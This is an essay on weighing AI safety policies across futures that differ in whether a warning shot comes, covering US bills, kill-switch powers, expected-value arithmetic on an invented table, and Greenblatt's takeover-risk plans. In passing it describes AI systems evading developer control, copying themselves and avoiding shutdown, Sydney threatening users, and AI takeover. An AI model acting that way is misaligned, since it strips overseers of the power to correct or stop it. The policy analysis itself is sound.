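# Judging AI policies by the future scenarios in which they help

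## Why a policy's value depends on the future it meets

A law that governs artificial intelligence can do a great deal of good in one future and almost none in another. Three measures that a legislature could work on today illustrate this. A reporting duty, which requires AI companies to tell a government agency about accidents and test results, helps most where danger would otherwise go unseen or unexplained. A shelf-ready bill is one that somebody has drafted, and found sponsors for, before the event that makes its passage possible. It is very useful if a frightening accident sends legislators looking for a text to vote on, and nearly useless if the accident never comes. Binding safety rules apply to companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. They matter most when no accident comes, because little else would then make a government act in time.

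People who judge AI policies by scenario ask in which futures each proposal would help, and how much, before they ask which proposal is best. A scenario describes how events could unfold, and its writer need not think it likely. The scenarios that matter here differ mainly in whether and how clearly the danger of AI becomes visible before a catastrophe.

### The companies and the dangers

The debate concerns the few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are known as frontier AI developers. The Biden administration proposed that they report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) count about five companies that the rule would have covered. The frontier is hard to define in law. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill,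 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model whose base had apparently cost under $6 million in its final training run.

Legislators have also had to define "catastrophic" in numbers. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

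That last danger, loss of control, is the least familiar. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that one House bill defines it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, this definition includes fairly small mishaps. But people worry most about human extinction, or a world in which people have permanently lost the power to steer their own future. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, points out that even a massive cyberattack would not directly threaten humanity's future. Smaller disasters can still make these worst outcomes more likely if they erode society's ability to respond, or less likely if they frighten people into taking precautions.

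### What kinds of policy are on offer

Disclosure rules are the lightest kind of regulation, and most AI safety law so far consists of them. Transparency duties make companies publish documents, while reporting duties make them send information to an agency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require publication, chiefly of safety policies that leading companies were already writing voluntarily. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for more detail, some of which companies send to a regulator. Winter and Bullock want both duties, because published documents let academics and campaigners check a company's claims, while confidential reports can contain trade secrets that no company would publish. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that senators moved in September 2026 to have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection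 agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

A reporting duty can fail if its wording leaves its scope unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software components. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the European duty may be part of the reason.

Testing goes further, since somebody other than the developer checks what a model can do. There is disagreement over who that should be. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026, and each would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion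 draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use.

MONITOR would set up a licensing regime, in which a developer needs permission before it releases a model. SAFE would hold models to government-set standards and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. FRONTIER contains no binding federal standards.

Emergency powers let an official stop a system that is already running. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Winter and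 Bullock deliberately leave a large expansion of emergency powers off their list of recommendations. They concede that an official would want such powers in a real loss-of-control crisis, but that a government would also want them for punishing a company it dislikes.

Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a strong international agreement not to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until someone can prove it safe. Winter and Bullock think such a treaty has no realistic chance in the near future and would be a bad idea anyway.

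*Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 guide to the field, treats the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as one of seven design factors that recur across AI policy. A single bill can do both, on different schedules. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027 and a serious accident followed that summer, officials could halt a model but would have no safety standards to hold it to. Rules can also be conditional. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then commitments, which bind companies only after a trigger, an observable condition that lawmakers set in advance.

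### Three futures, sorted by warning

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that could show people that a much larger AI danger is real. In a clear case, an AI system escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital network for a week. Investigators trace the outage to the system, the company admits it, and most policymakers conclude that a more capable model would cause more harm, while there is still time to act.

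The same outage would be a weak warning shot if the people who would have to act kept disputing its cause, size or meaning. For example, the company might blame a contractor, two agencies might disagree about whether human hackers were behind it, and half the legislature might treat it as ordinary crime. In the remaining scenario, no such incident happens, or no one outside a company hears about it, and the catastrophe is the first unmistakable evidence of the danger.

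The first two cases differ mostly in how people interpret the event, so we cannot tell from an accident's severity which scenario has arrived. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that an event warns only people who already have some idea of what it would mean, and that without this preparation the usual result is confusion, misattribution or a tragedy that everyone gets used to. This argument is based on how people tend to think, not on a count of cases, but it gives a reason to take the weak scenario as seriously as the two tidier ones.

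Policy can also change which scenario occurs. Dickens argues that alarming behaviour is more likely to come to light if companies must publish their safety tests and the law protects employees who speak up. A disclosure law might therefore produce a warning where there would otherwise have been none.

### Why advocates have to choose

An advocate could in principle push for all of these measures at once, but Congress passes very few bills. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In 2023, by Winter and Bullock's figure, Congress passed 27 bills in total that became law. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

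An alarming event can open a legislative window, a limited period in which a law that opponents had blocked can pass. In the summer of 2026, there was a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and several cross-party bills gained attention. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was essentially shut by 16 September.

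Dickens thinks campaigners' time is probably better spent on strong rules than weak ones, because weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction on their own and there may not be much time before superintelligence. But supporting a weaker bill doesn't always take effort away from a stronger one. For example, an organisation can speak in favour of SB 53 without hurting a stronger bill if no stronger bill is competing with it.

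Political capital is harder to regain than hours. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) warned that Anthropic's draft bill could use up the political opportunity to regulate and forestall stronger regulation later. A month earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups made a similar argument in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories called for, at a minimum, binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, and urged Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones.

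So an advocate's choice of what to work on is a bet about the future, even if the advocate doesn't realize it. Someone who expects a clear warning shot has good reason to spend this year drafting bills and finding sponsors, while someone who expects none has to fight for binding rules now, when votes are hardest to get.

### From forecasts to scenarios

Convergence Analysis bases its case for scenarios on the poor record of forecasting, the obvious way to decide which future a policy should be designed for. In a large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues, respondents disagreed widely and their answers changed with the wording of the questions, so the researchers warned against treating the results as a reliable guide. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the crowd narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different questions,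 rated the site's forecasts more favorably but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and transformative AI has never arrived before.

In a long tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did, and the two groups had still not converged after months of debate, despite incentives to persuade one another. One group may well be nearer the truth, but a legislator has no way to tell which, and the same policy can look essential on the experts' estimates and wasteful on the superforecasters'. Convergence Analysis concludes that forecasts alone do not provide the clarity needed to choose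 between AI governance options, and recommends testing each strategy across several plausible futures.

The method still requires forecasting. A perfect strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, so someone has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely. The method helps by showing forecasters which question is worth their effort.

Early work varied one thing at a time. The economist Anton Korinek compared business as usual with human-level AI arriving in about 20 years or about five. Anthropic varied how hard it is to make AI safe, from optimistic to pessimistic. Combining the two gives nine scenarios, which a person can still think through one by one. Adding more variables soon makes this impractical. In a study of EU competition law, Hua and Belfield chose variables that combine into 486 scenarios, so they considered each variable separately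 and missed most of the interactions. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables with more than 15 million combinations and used a computer method to reduce them to four scenarios. Their method relied on expert forecasts to decide which combinations belong together, so it brought back the original problem of having to predict the future.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, gives policymakers five scenarios for stress-testing their plans, sorted by how fast AI improves and how many actors control it. In one, "Plateau", progress stalls by late 2026. The stall did not come on that schedule. In December 2026, Hashim and colleagues still thought 18 months was a very long wait for safety rules, given the pace of AI. A scenario can be useful even after its dates have passed, since progress could still stall later.

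Other writers have sorted futures by politics. For example, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans that need progressively less political will. Sorting by warning shots is closely related, because an alarming event is one of the few things that can raise political will quickly. Solender observes that crises are now the most common occasion for cross-party laws in Congress. The practice of judging policies by scenario is new and has no canonical text or agreed list of scenarios, and much of its literature consists of essays, blog posts and think-tank papers.

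### The cost of guarding against nothing

Some people doubt that there is any catastrophe to prepare for. Solender reports that President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". More measured sceptics, such as the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, want governments to enforce existing law and otherwise let developers build without asking permission. If these sceptics are right, every safety rule has drawbacks and little benefit.

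Excessive regulation can do great harm. Winter and Bullock argue that it kept out nuclear power, a clean source of energy, and that air pollution probably cut short hundreds of thousands of lives as a result. They prefer measures that cost little if the danger never appears, such as reporting duties, evaluations and skilled staff. If AI progress stalls, most of these measures would turn out to be redundant, and taxpayers would bear the loss. Winter and Bullock would accept even a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money on a given measure, but they do not extend that tolerance to rules that hold back innovation.

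The future sceptics expect, in which AI is harmless, looks much the same until late on as one in which AI is deadly but gives no warning. Binding rules are a waste in the first future and may be the only protection in the second, where waiting for proof would mean acting too late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2025, says that "evidence-based" rhetoric served to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985, and argues that regulators should first adopt policies that produce evidence. It sets out 15 regulatory goals for doing so, and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States all have substantial room to do more.

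## Measuring a policy's benefit scenario by scenario

To compare policies across several futures, an advocate needs an overall value for each policy. The calculation starts with the policy's marginal benefit in a single scenario, which is the outcome with the policy minus the outcome without it.

Governments and companies would usually do something even if nobody had prepared the policy, and what they would do is called the default response. Suppose an AI system disables a hospital network, and Congress, with no bill ready, would take ten weeks to write and pass an emergency law. That law is part of the default response. If a prepared bill would have passed in two weeks, its benefit is the eight weeks saved, plus whatever it does better than the emergency law. An advocate who leaves out the default response will credit the bill with everything good that follows the accident.

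To get an overall value, multiply the marginal benefit in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, add up the results, and multiply the total by the chance that legislators adopt the policy at all:

expected value = chance of enactment × sum over scenarios of [probability × (outcome with the policy − outcome without it)]

Outcomes can be in lives, money or anything else, provided that every scenario uses the same unit.

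### An invented example

Every number in this table is invented. The unit is percentage points of catastrophe risk, and the last column assumes for now that each policy is certain to pass.

| | Clear warning shot | Weak warning shot | No warning | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Risk of catastrophe with no new policy | 10 | 20 | 30 | 19 |
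| Points removed by a reporting law | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Points removed by a shelf-ready bill | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Points removed by binding rules | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 |

The total for the reporting law is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8. Each entry is the policy's benefit minus its drawbacks. Binding rules might, for example, remove four points of risk but delay some useful medicines. If the evaluator would accept one extra point of risk to avoid that delay, the entry is three.

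People often confuse how likely a scenario is, how bad it is and how much a policy changes it. The no-warning scenario is the most dangerous in the table, but it contributes only 6 of the 19 points of total risk. The weak scenario contributes 10 because it is much more likely. Neither figure shows where a policy helps most. The shelf-ready bill helps most in the safest scenario and not at all in the most dangerous one. Someone who argues that we should prepare for the no-warning scenario because it is the most dangerous still has to say how likely it is and which policy would change it.

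Binding rules help more than either rival policy when no warning comes, but the largest part of their value (1.5 of 3.4 points) comes from the weak scenario, because it is more likely. An advocate could therefore support them even while doubting that the catastrophe will come without warning.

The three totals are close. If the clear scenario had a probability of 0.5 and the weak one 0.3, the shelf-ready bill would have the highest total, at 4.1 points. So when people dispute the probabilities, it helps to know the break-even probabilities, at which two policies have equal totals. It also helps to know each policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available choice in a given scenario.

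### The chance of passing

Legislators will accept some of the three policies more readily than others. Suppose the reporting law has a 50 per cent chance of enactment and binding rules have 20 per cent. The shelf-ready bill gets 90 per cent, because enacting it here only means that somebody drafts it and finds sponsors. The 7 and the 2 already include the chance that Congress passes it after an accident. The shelf-ready bill then moves from last place to first, with an expected value of 2.8, compared with 1.9 for the reporting law and 0.7 for binding rules.

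To decide where to spend a year, an advocate also needs to know how much their own work would raise each policy's chance of passing. If a campaign would lift the reporting law's chance from 50 to 55 per cent, it adds 0.19 points (0.05 × 3.8). If a campaign of the same cost would lift the chance of binding rules from 20 to 30 per cent, it adds 0.34. So the policy with the lowest expected value can still be the best one to work on. This is one way to make sense of Dickens's preference for campaigning on strong rules even though weak ones pass more easily.

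The formula uses a single chance of enactment because it assumes the vote comes before anyone knows which scenario has arrived. If a law might pass later, each scenario needs its own chance of enactment inside the sum. Suppose binding rules would pass half the time after a clear warning shot, a tenth of the time after a weak one, and never without a warning. The average chance is still 20 per cent, but the expected value drops from 0.68 to 0.60. The five-point benefit in the no-warning scenario, which was the main argument for the rules, adds nothing to the total because the rules never pass in that scenario.

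### When the policy changes the odds

So far the probabilities have stayed fixed, but a reporting law can also change them by revealing a hidden accident, which turns "no warning" into a weak warning.

Suppose the law moves five points of probability from "none" to "weak", so that the probabilities become 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15. This example treats the law's cost as negligible, so its net figures are pure reductions in risk. With the law in force, the risks in the three scenarios are 8, 14 and 29 per cent, and the total risk is 0.3 × 8 + 0.55 × 14 + 0.15 × 29 = 14.45 per cent. Without the law it was 19 per cent, so the gain is 4.55 points instead of 3.8. The extra 0.75 comes from moving five points of probability from a scenario with a 29 per cent risk to one with a 14 per cent risk.

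That extra gain assumes that the risk would be 14 per cent after a disclosure forced by the law, but the 14 per cent is an average over futures in which the accident would have come to light anyway. Futures in which a company would have hidden the accident may be more dangerous for other reasons, such as a reckless company or a weak regulator. The gain from disclosure should include only the effect of precautions that people take because of it. If these futures still carried a risk of 24 per cent after the disclosure, the law's total gain would be 4.05.

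A policy can also make worse scenarios more likely. For example, a rule might make small accidents rarer but leave large ones as likely as before. If it moves five points of probability from "clear" to "none" in the original table, it adds one point to the total risk (0.05 × 20). Fewer accidents are good in themselves, but the rule would have to lower the risk by more than one point in some other way to make a catastrophe less likely.

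### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

In October 2025, Greenblatt published estimates of roughly this kind for AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals people did not intend seize control. The plans run from A to E, ordered by how much political will the world can muster.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work while AI improves slowly and under control. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years and devotes it to safety. In Plan C there is no government-secured lead, so the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems through arrangements that might be "janky". In Plan D even the company barely supports the effort. A small internal team, perhaps ten people, uses a limited share of the computing power to have the models do safety research and to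 prepare a handover that is plausibly safe. In Plan E hardly anyone is trying, so the main task is to create political will.

Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at about 7 per cent under Plan A, 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E, but recommended that most effort go into Plans C and D rather than Plan A, and stressed the part that company staff and leaders would play. This makes more sense given that moving from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 points of risk and takes a handful of committed people inside each company, whereas the further 38-point reduction under Plan A requires an agreement between rival powers.

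Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about the agreement and now estimates the risk under Plan A at about 19 per cent. The estimate for Plan D is still about 45 per cent, so the gain from moving from D to A falls from 38 points to 26. If the older estimate for Plan E still holds, moving from E to D now reduces the risk more than moving from D to A.

These differences are not strictly marginal benefits. A world in which the United States and China sign a treaty and keep to it probably also has more careful companies and more capable officials than a world in Plan D, and these account for some of the 26 points. To isolate the treaty's contribution, we would have to compare the same world with and without it.

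A later set of estimates comes closer to that. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote with five others, is a long scenario from July 2026 in which the two governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It keeps the letters but changes some of the plans: Plan B now means sabotaging China's AI programme, Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, and a new Plan S halts development indefinitely. Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimated how each of the plans from A to D would turn out if somebody attempted it from early 2029, so all four have the same starting point.

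Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, tabulates the results. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 per cent chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI, against 25 per cent for Plan D. That is a gain of 47 percentage points, compared with Greenblatt's current estimate of 26. The two wrote the same scenario together, but their estimates of the benefit of its central recommendation differ by a factor of nearly two. Lifland says he has little confidence in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

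For anyone interested in ordinary legislation, the most useful comparison in Lifland's estimates is between Plan C and Plan C+. In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, and there is no domestic regulation. Plan C+ adds domestic regulation, along with measures such as export controls, and the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Five percentage points is a modest gain for what might be several major laws, and some of it may come from the export controls, but it is still larger than any of the totals in the invented table.

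### Working for a better plan or preparing for a worse one

Five of the scenario's authors, including Greenblatt and Lifland, also estimated how likely each plan is. Their estimates range from 3 to 15 per cent for Plan A and from 25 to 50 per cent for Plan D. These figures let us compare making Plan A more likely with making Plan D safer, a choice people usually argue about in general terms. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces total risk by 0.47 points on Lifland's numbers and 0.26 on Greenblatt's revised ones. Cutting the risk within Plan D by one point reduces total risk by 0.25 to 0.5 points, depending on how likely Plan D is. A one-point change of either kind is worth about the same, so the debate should be about which is easier to achieve.

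A similar argument broke out in the autumn of 2026. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorts the plans into two groups. "Plan A" covers any global pause. "Plan C" covers a world where the race continues and the more careful companies use whatever lead they have, at the last possible moment, for safety research with very advanced AI. Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for a pause while staying ready to carry out Plan C well. The essay argues against the view that careful companies must stop unilaterally, and their employees must resign, whatever everyone else does. Alexander thinks this gives up much of the chance of a competent Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of a pause.

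Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disputes the size of that increase, arguing that leaving the major companies and raising the alarm obviously works. Mowshowitz also thinks it is wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone, and no estimate of expected value will settle that objection.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) raises a different problem in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Plan C in practice means building powerful AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of less careful rivals. If so, preparing for a race also contributes to it. Lifland's figures help show how much this could matter. Suppose preparation cuts the risk within Plan C from 60 to 55 per cent, and Plan C has a 15 per cent chance of happening. Preparation then lowers the overall risk by 0.75 percentage points, but this benefit disappears if it also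 moves slightly less than three percentage points of probability from Plan A to Plan C. Nobody has measured that shift, and it could easily be smaller or larger than three points, so Alexander's idea of a backup carries a risk but isn't clearly a mistake.

### Planning only for the futures in which one's work matters

People who expect the worst sometimes ignore the futures they cannot affect. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends a version of this in reply to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks humanity is very likely doomed. In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game. It makes sense to play as if one of them is coming, because if none comes, the player loses anyway.

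An advocate can ignore futures in which no AI policy makes a difference, but only when comparing AI policies with each other. If we add such a future to the invented example, with a probability of 40 per cent, and scale the other probabilities down to make room, the reporting law is worth 2.3 points, binding rules 2.0 and the shelf-ready bill 1.9, leaving aside the chances of passing. Every value shrinks by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. The added future does matter to someone choosing between AI policy and, say, pandemic preparedness, because it lowers the value of all three AI policies.

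The condition that the policies make no difference in the ignored future often fails because policies have costs. Suppose the fourth future is the one sceptics expect, in which AI is harmless. Binding rules would still slow developers down. If that does as much damage as one point of catastrophe risk, the value of the rules falls to 1.6 and they drop from second place to last. An advocate who plans only for dangerous futures will miss this cost, though the legislators who have to vote for the rules will probably notice it.

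It is a worse mistake to pick a favourable future and treat it as certain, and the mistake grows with each condition that future requires. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on. For example, AI must improve without large unexpected jumps, tests must reveal dangerous abilities where they exist, and Google must devote enough computing power to safety research even when other uses would be more profitable. The plan fails if any of the eight fails. If the conditions are independent and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance that all eight hold is only 43 per cent, and at 80 per cent each it is 17 per cent.

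Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's conditions can also make the plan look worse than it is, since the conditions are rarely independent. If AI improves smoothly, people are more likely to have time to find fixes, so these two conditions tend to hold together. The probability that both hold is then higher than the product of their separate probabilities, though never higher than the probability of the less likely one.

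The shelf-ready bill shows how the mistake gets into a policy estimate. Its invented benefit after a clear warning shot was 7 points, out of a risk of 10. That benefit depends on legislators choosing this text over others and passing it largely intact, and on officials enforcing it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the one before, all three happen 51 per cent of the time. If the bill does nothing when a step fails, its benefit cannot exceed 5.1 points, even if it removes all the remaining risk when every step succeeds. Using 5.1 instead of 7 lowers the bill's weighted total from 3.1 to about 2.5. The original 7 looked reasonable because it is natural to picture the bill working and estimate from there.

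One remedy is for a proposal's author to try to describe, in plausible detail, a scenario in which it succeeds. The AI Futures Project calls this scenario scrutiny. The group thinks that most AI policy proposals fail this test, because they turn out less likely to work than they seemed or have worse side effects than their supporters admit. Any one detailed scenario is unlikely to happen. Writing it helps to find missing conditions, but a coherent scenario does not make those conditions probable.

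Another approach is to choose actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can work where another fails. Three measures that each have a 50 per cent chance of working give an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one does, if their failures are independent. If all three fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 50 per cent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this problem for technical safety methods, which developers increasingly layer because no single method guarantees safety. Laws can also fail together. A hostile administration could leave the reporting office unstaffed, veto the shelf-ready bill and decline to enforce the binding rules.

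Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* favours measures that help a little if they succeed a little, and that still help when other measures are neglected. For example, a voluntary safety standard with many loopholes can still help, since companies that have signed it may move more carefully to avoid bad publicity and unhappy staff. Better security may also help even if it only makes stealing a model take months. Karnofsky prefers such measures because he believes we have a fair chance of avoiding takeover even if little changes, and that each improvement adds to that chance. People who think survival requires several difficult things to go right at once have less reason to value partial success, because achieving only some of them may not be enough to save anyone.

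## What makes a warning shot clear, weak or absent

Giving a scenario a probability is only useful if people can tell which scenario an event belongs to. A clear warning shot convinces most policymakers that AI caused it and that worse is to come, while a weak one leaves them arguing. A warning shot is absent if no alarming event happens, if nobody outside the company hears about it, or if it comes too late to act on.

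An event can be convincing and still come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an online essay, describes a point of no return after which catastrophe is inevitable, though people may be happy and not notice that they have passed it. One researcher quoted in the essay named an AI taking control of a data centre as something that would change their mind about the danger, but by then it would probably be too late.

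The essay calls a warning shot convincing if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. That definition is too strict for comparing policies, because it assumes what policymakers will want to do, and we are trying to measure how much a prepared bill would change what they do. We therefore define a clear warning shot only by what policymakers believe about the danger.

### Who has to be convinced

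The policymakers who matter for a warning shot are the ones who decide on the measure in question. A company's leaders can withdraw a model in an afternoon, but a law needs legislators, who answer to the public. The same accident can therefore be a clear warning for a shutdown order and a weak one for a statute. Researchers have little formal power, but everyone else relies on them to work out what a system did.

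Legislators are often the hardest people to convince before an incident. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that governments are reactive by design, and that after an incident campaigners can ask them to respond to an actual failure instead of a forecast. But legislators may disagree about what happened. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, political groups now have different pictures of the world, each shaped by its own algorithm. If one party sees an AI accident and the other sees a foreign attack, the warning is weak whatever investigators find.

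The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* provides some evidence on what would persuade different people. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. They spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate started at 0.1 per cent and the worried group's at 25 per cent, and neither moved much during the project.

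Real-world demonstrations would do most to move the sceptics. If an evaluation group found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, that group's median would fall to 6 per cent, while the sceptics' would not change. Each group trusted people who already agreed with it, so who explains an accident may matter a good deal.

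An estimate of 1 per cent is high for a risk of this kind, although the essay on convincing warning shots calls it still not much. Many of the sceptics were already worried by their own much lower estimates. A legislator could stay a sceptic by the standards of this debate and still have good reason to vote for a safety law.

### What an event needs to produce a response

Researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight conditions that an event must meet to lead to effective action. The table applies them to two commonly discussed cases.

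| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: it has a real chance of happening | Plausible | Plausible |
| Timely: people can still act afterwards | Doubtful | Plausible |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden: it happens too fast for people to get used to it | Yes | Doubtful |
| Unexpected: it makes people rethink what they believed | Yes | Doubtful |
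| Attributed: people believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Response available: a policy and its advocates are ready | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 per cent and the general public 35 per cent. The experts saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs at all, will come by 2031, which implies a roughly 15 per cent chance of one by then. Respondents most often expected infrastructure failures caused by AI errors, or cyberattacks. They disagreed about whether warning events would lead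 to protective rules before a much larger catastrophe.

A pandemic would get people's attention, but they might never connect it with AI. Scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from, or where the 1918 influenza began. To blame AI, investigators would also have to show that whoever made the pathogen had needed a model's help, and the pathogen might carry no trace of that help.

The best evidence would be the AI company's record of the conversations. But the company may have kept only the conversations that its filters marked as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to mark the conversation. The company might also prefer to hide its part in the attack. A competent attacker could split the work between several accounts, or avoid monitored services by running an open model.

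Even a pandemic firmly attributed to AI might not turn people against the technology. Scientists would probably use AI in the emergency, and governments might want more of it afterwards, for example to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The pandemic would also keep officials busy while AI companies carried on much as before, and the chance to regulate AI could pass.

Cyberattacks have a different weakness, which is that people are used to them. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline but never touched the pipeline's controls. The operator shut down the pipeline, and drivers across the south-eastern United States ran short of fuel. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. If AI makes such attacks gradually more frequent and severe, there may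 be no single moment when legislators feel that something has changed.

Investigators have a better chance of tracing AI in cyberattacks. After a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed of the code changes was a clear sign of AI assistance. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed an operation in which its coding agent had done most of the work. Attribution can still take time. When a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, investigators could not immediately confirm whether AI was involved.

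A proven AI attack would probably lead to more spending on AI for defence. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 operation, it argued that the abilities that help attackers also make its model crucial to defenders. That argument will become less convincing if serious attacks continue despite AI defences. If a hostile state carried out an attack during a wider crisis, the public would probably turn against that state rather than against AI developers.

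The backlash condition sets a high bar because the researchers who proposed it want a halt. A legislator who responds to a cyberattack by funding AI defences may also vote for a smaller measure, such as making companies report attacks. But if criminals use AI to shut down a power grid, legislators could take it as a clear warning about misuse and still doubt that an AI system would ever act against its own developer. Some demonstrations may even speed up AI development. Generals who see one AI-programmed drone defeat ten ordinary ones will be convinced of what AI can do and will probably order more of it.

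The conditions also conflict with one another. People are more likely to understand an event if somebody has told them what to look for, but then it will surprise them less.

### Is the idea circular?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks that waiting for a warning shot is a mistake in principle. According to *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't said what evidence would convince them.

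Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats, so people treated them as a joke and Microsoft patched the behaviour. Gwern compares Sydney to a small child who threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because they know nearly all children grow into normal, moral adults, but we have no such assurance about AI.

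A near miss can also make people less careful. Some look at the false alarms of the Cold War and see how close the world came to nuclear war, while others point out that the war never happened. Gwern argues that many industrial accidents happen this way. Workers see early signs of trouble, nothing bad follows, and they learn to live with the problem until it causes a disaster.

Part of this objection depends on Gwern's narrow definition of a warning shot, which includes only events in which nothing bad happened. The week-long hospital outage imagined earlier would have victims, and nobody would find it funny. But people could still blame it on bad software, so Gwern's worry about interpretation also applies to harmful events.

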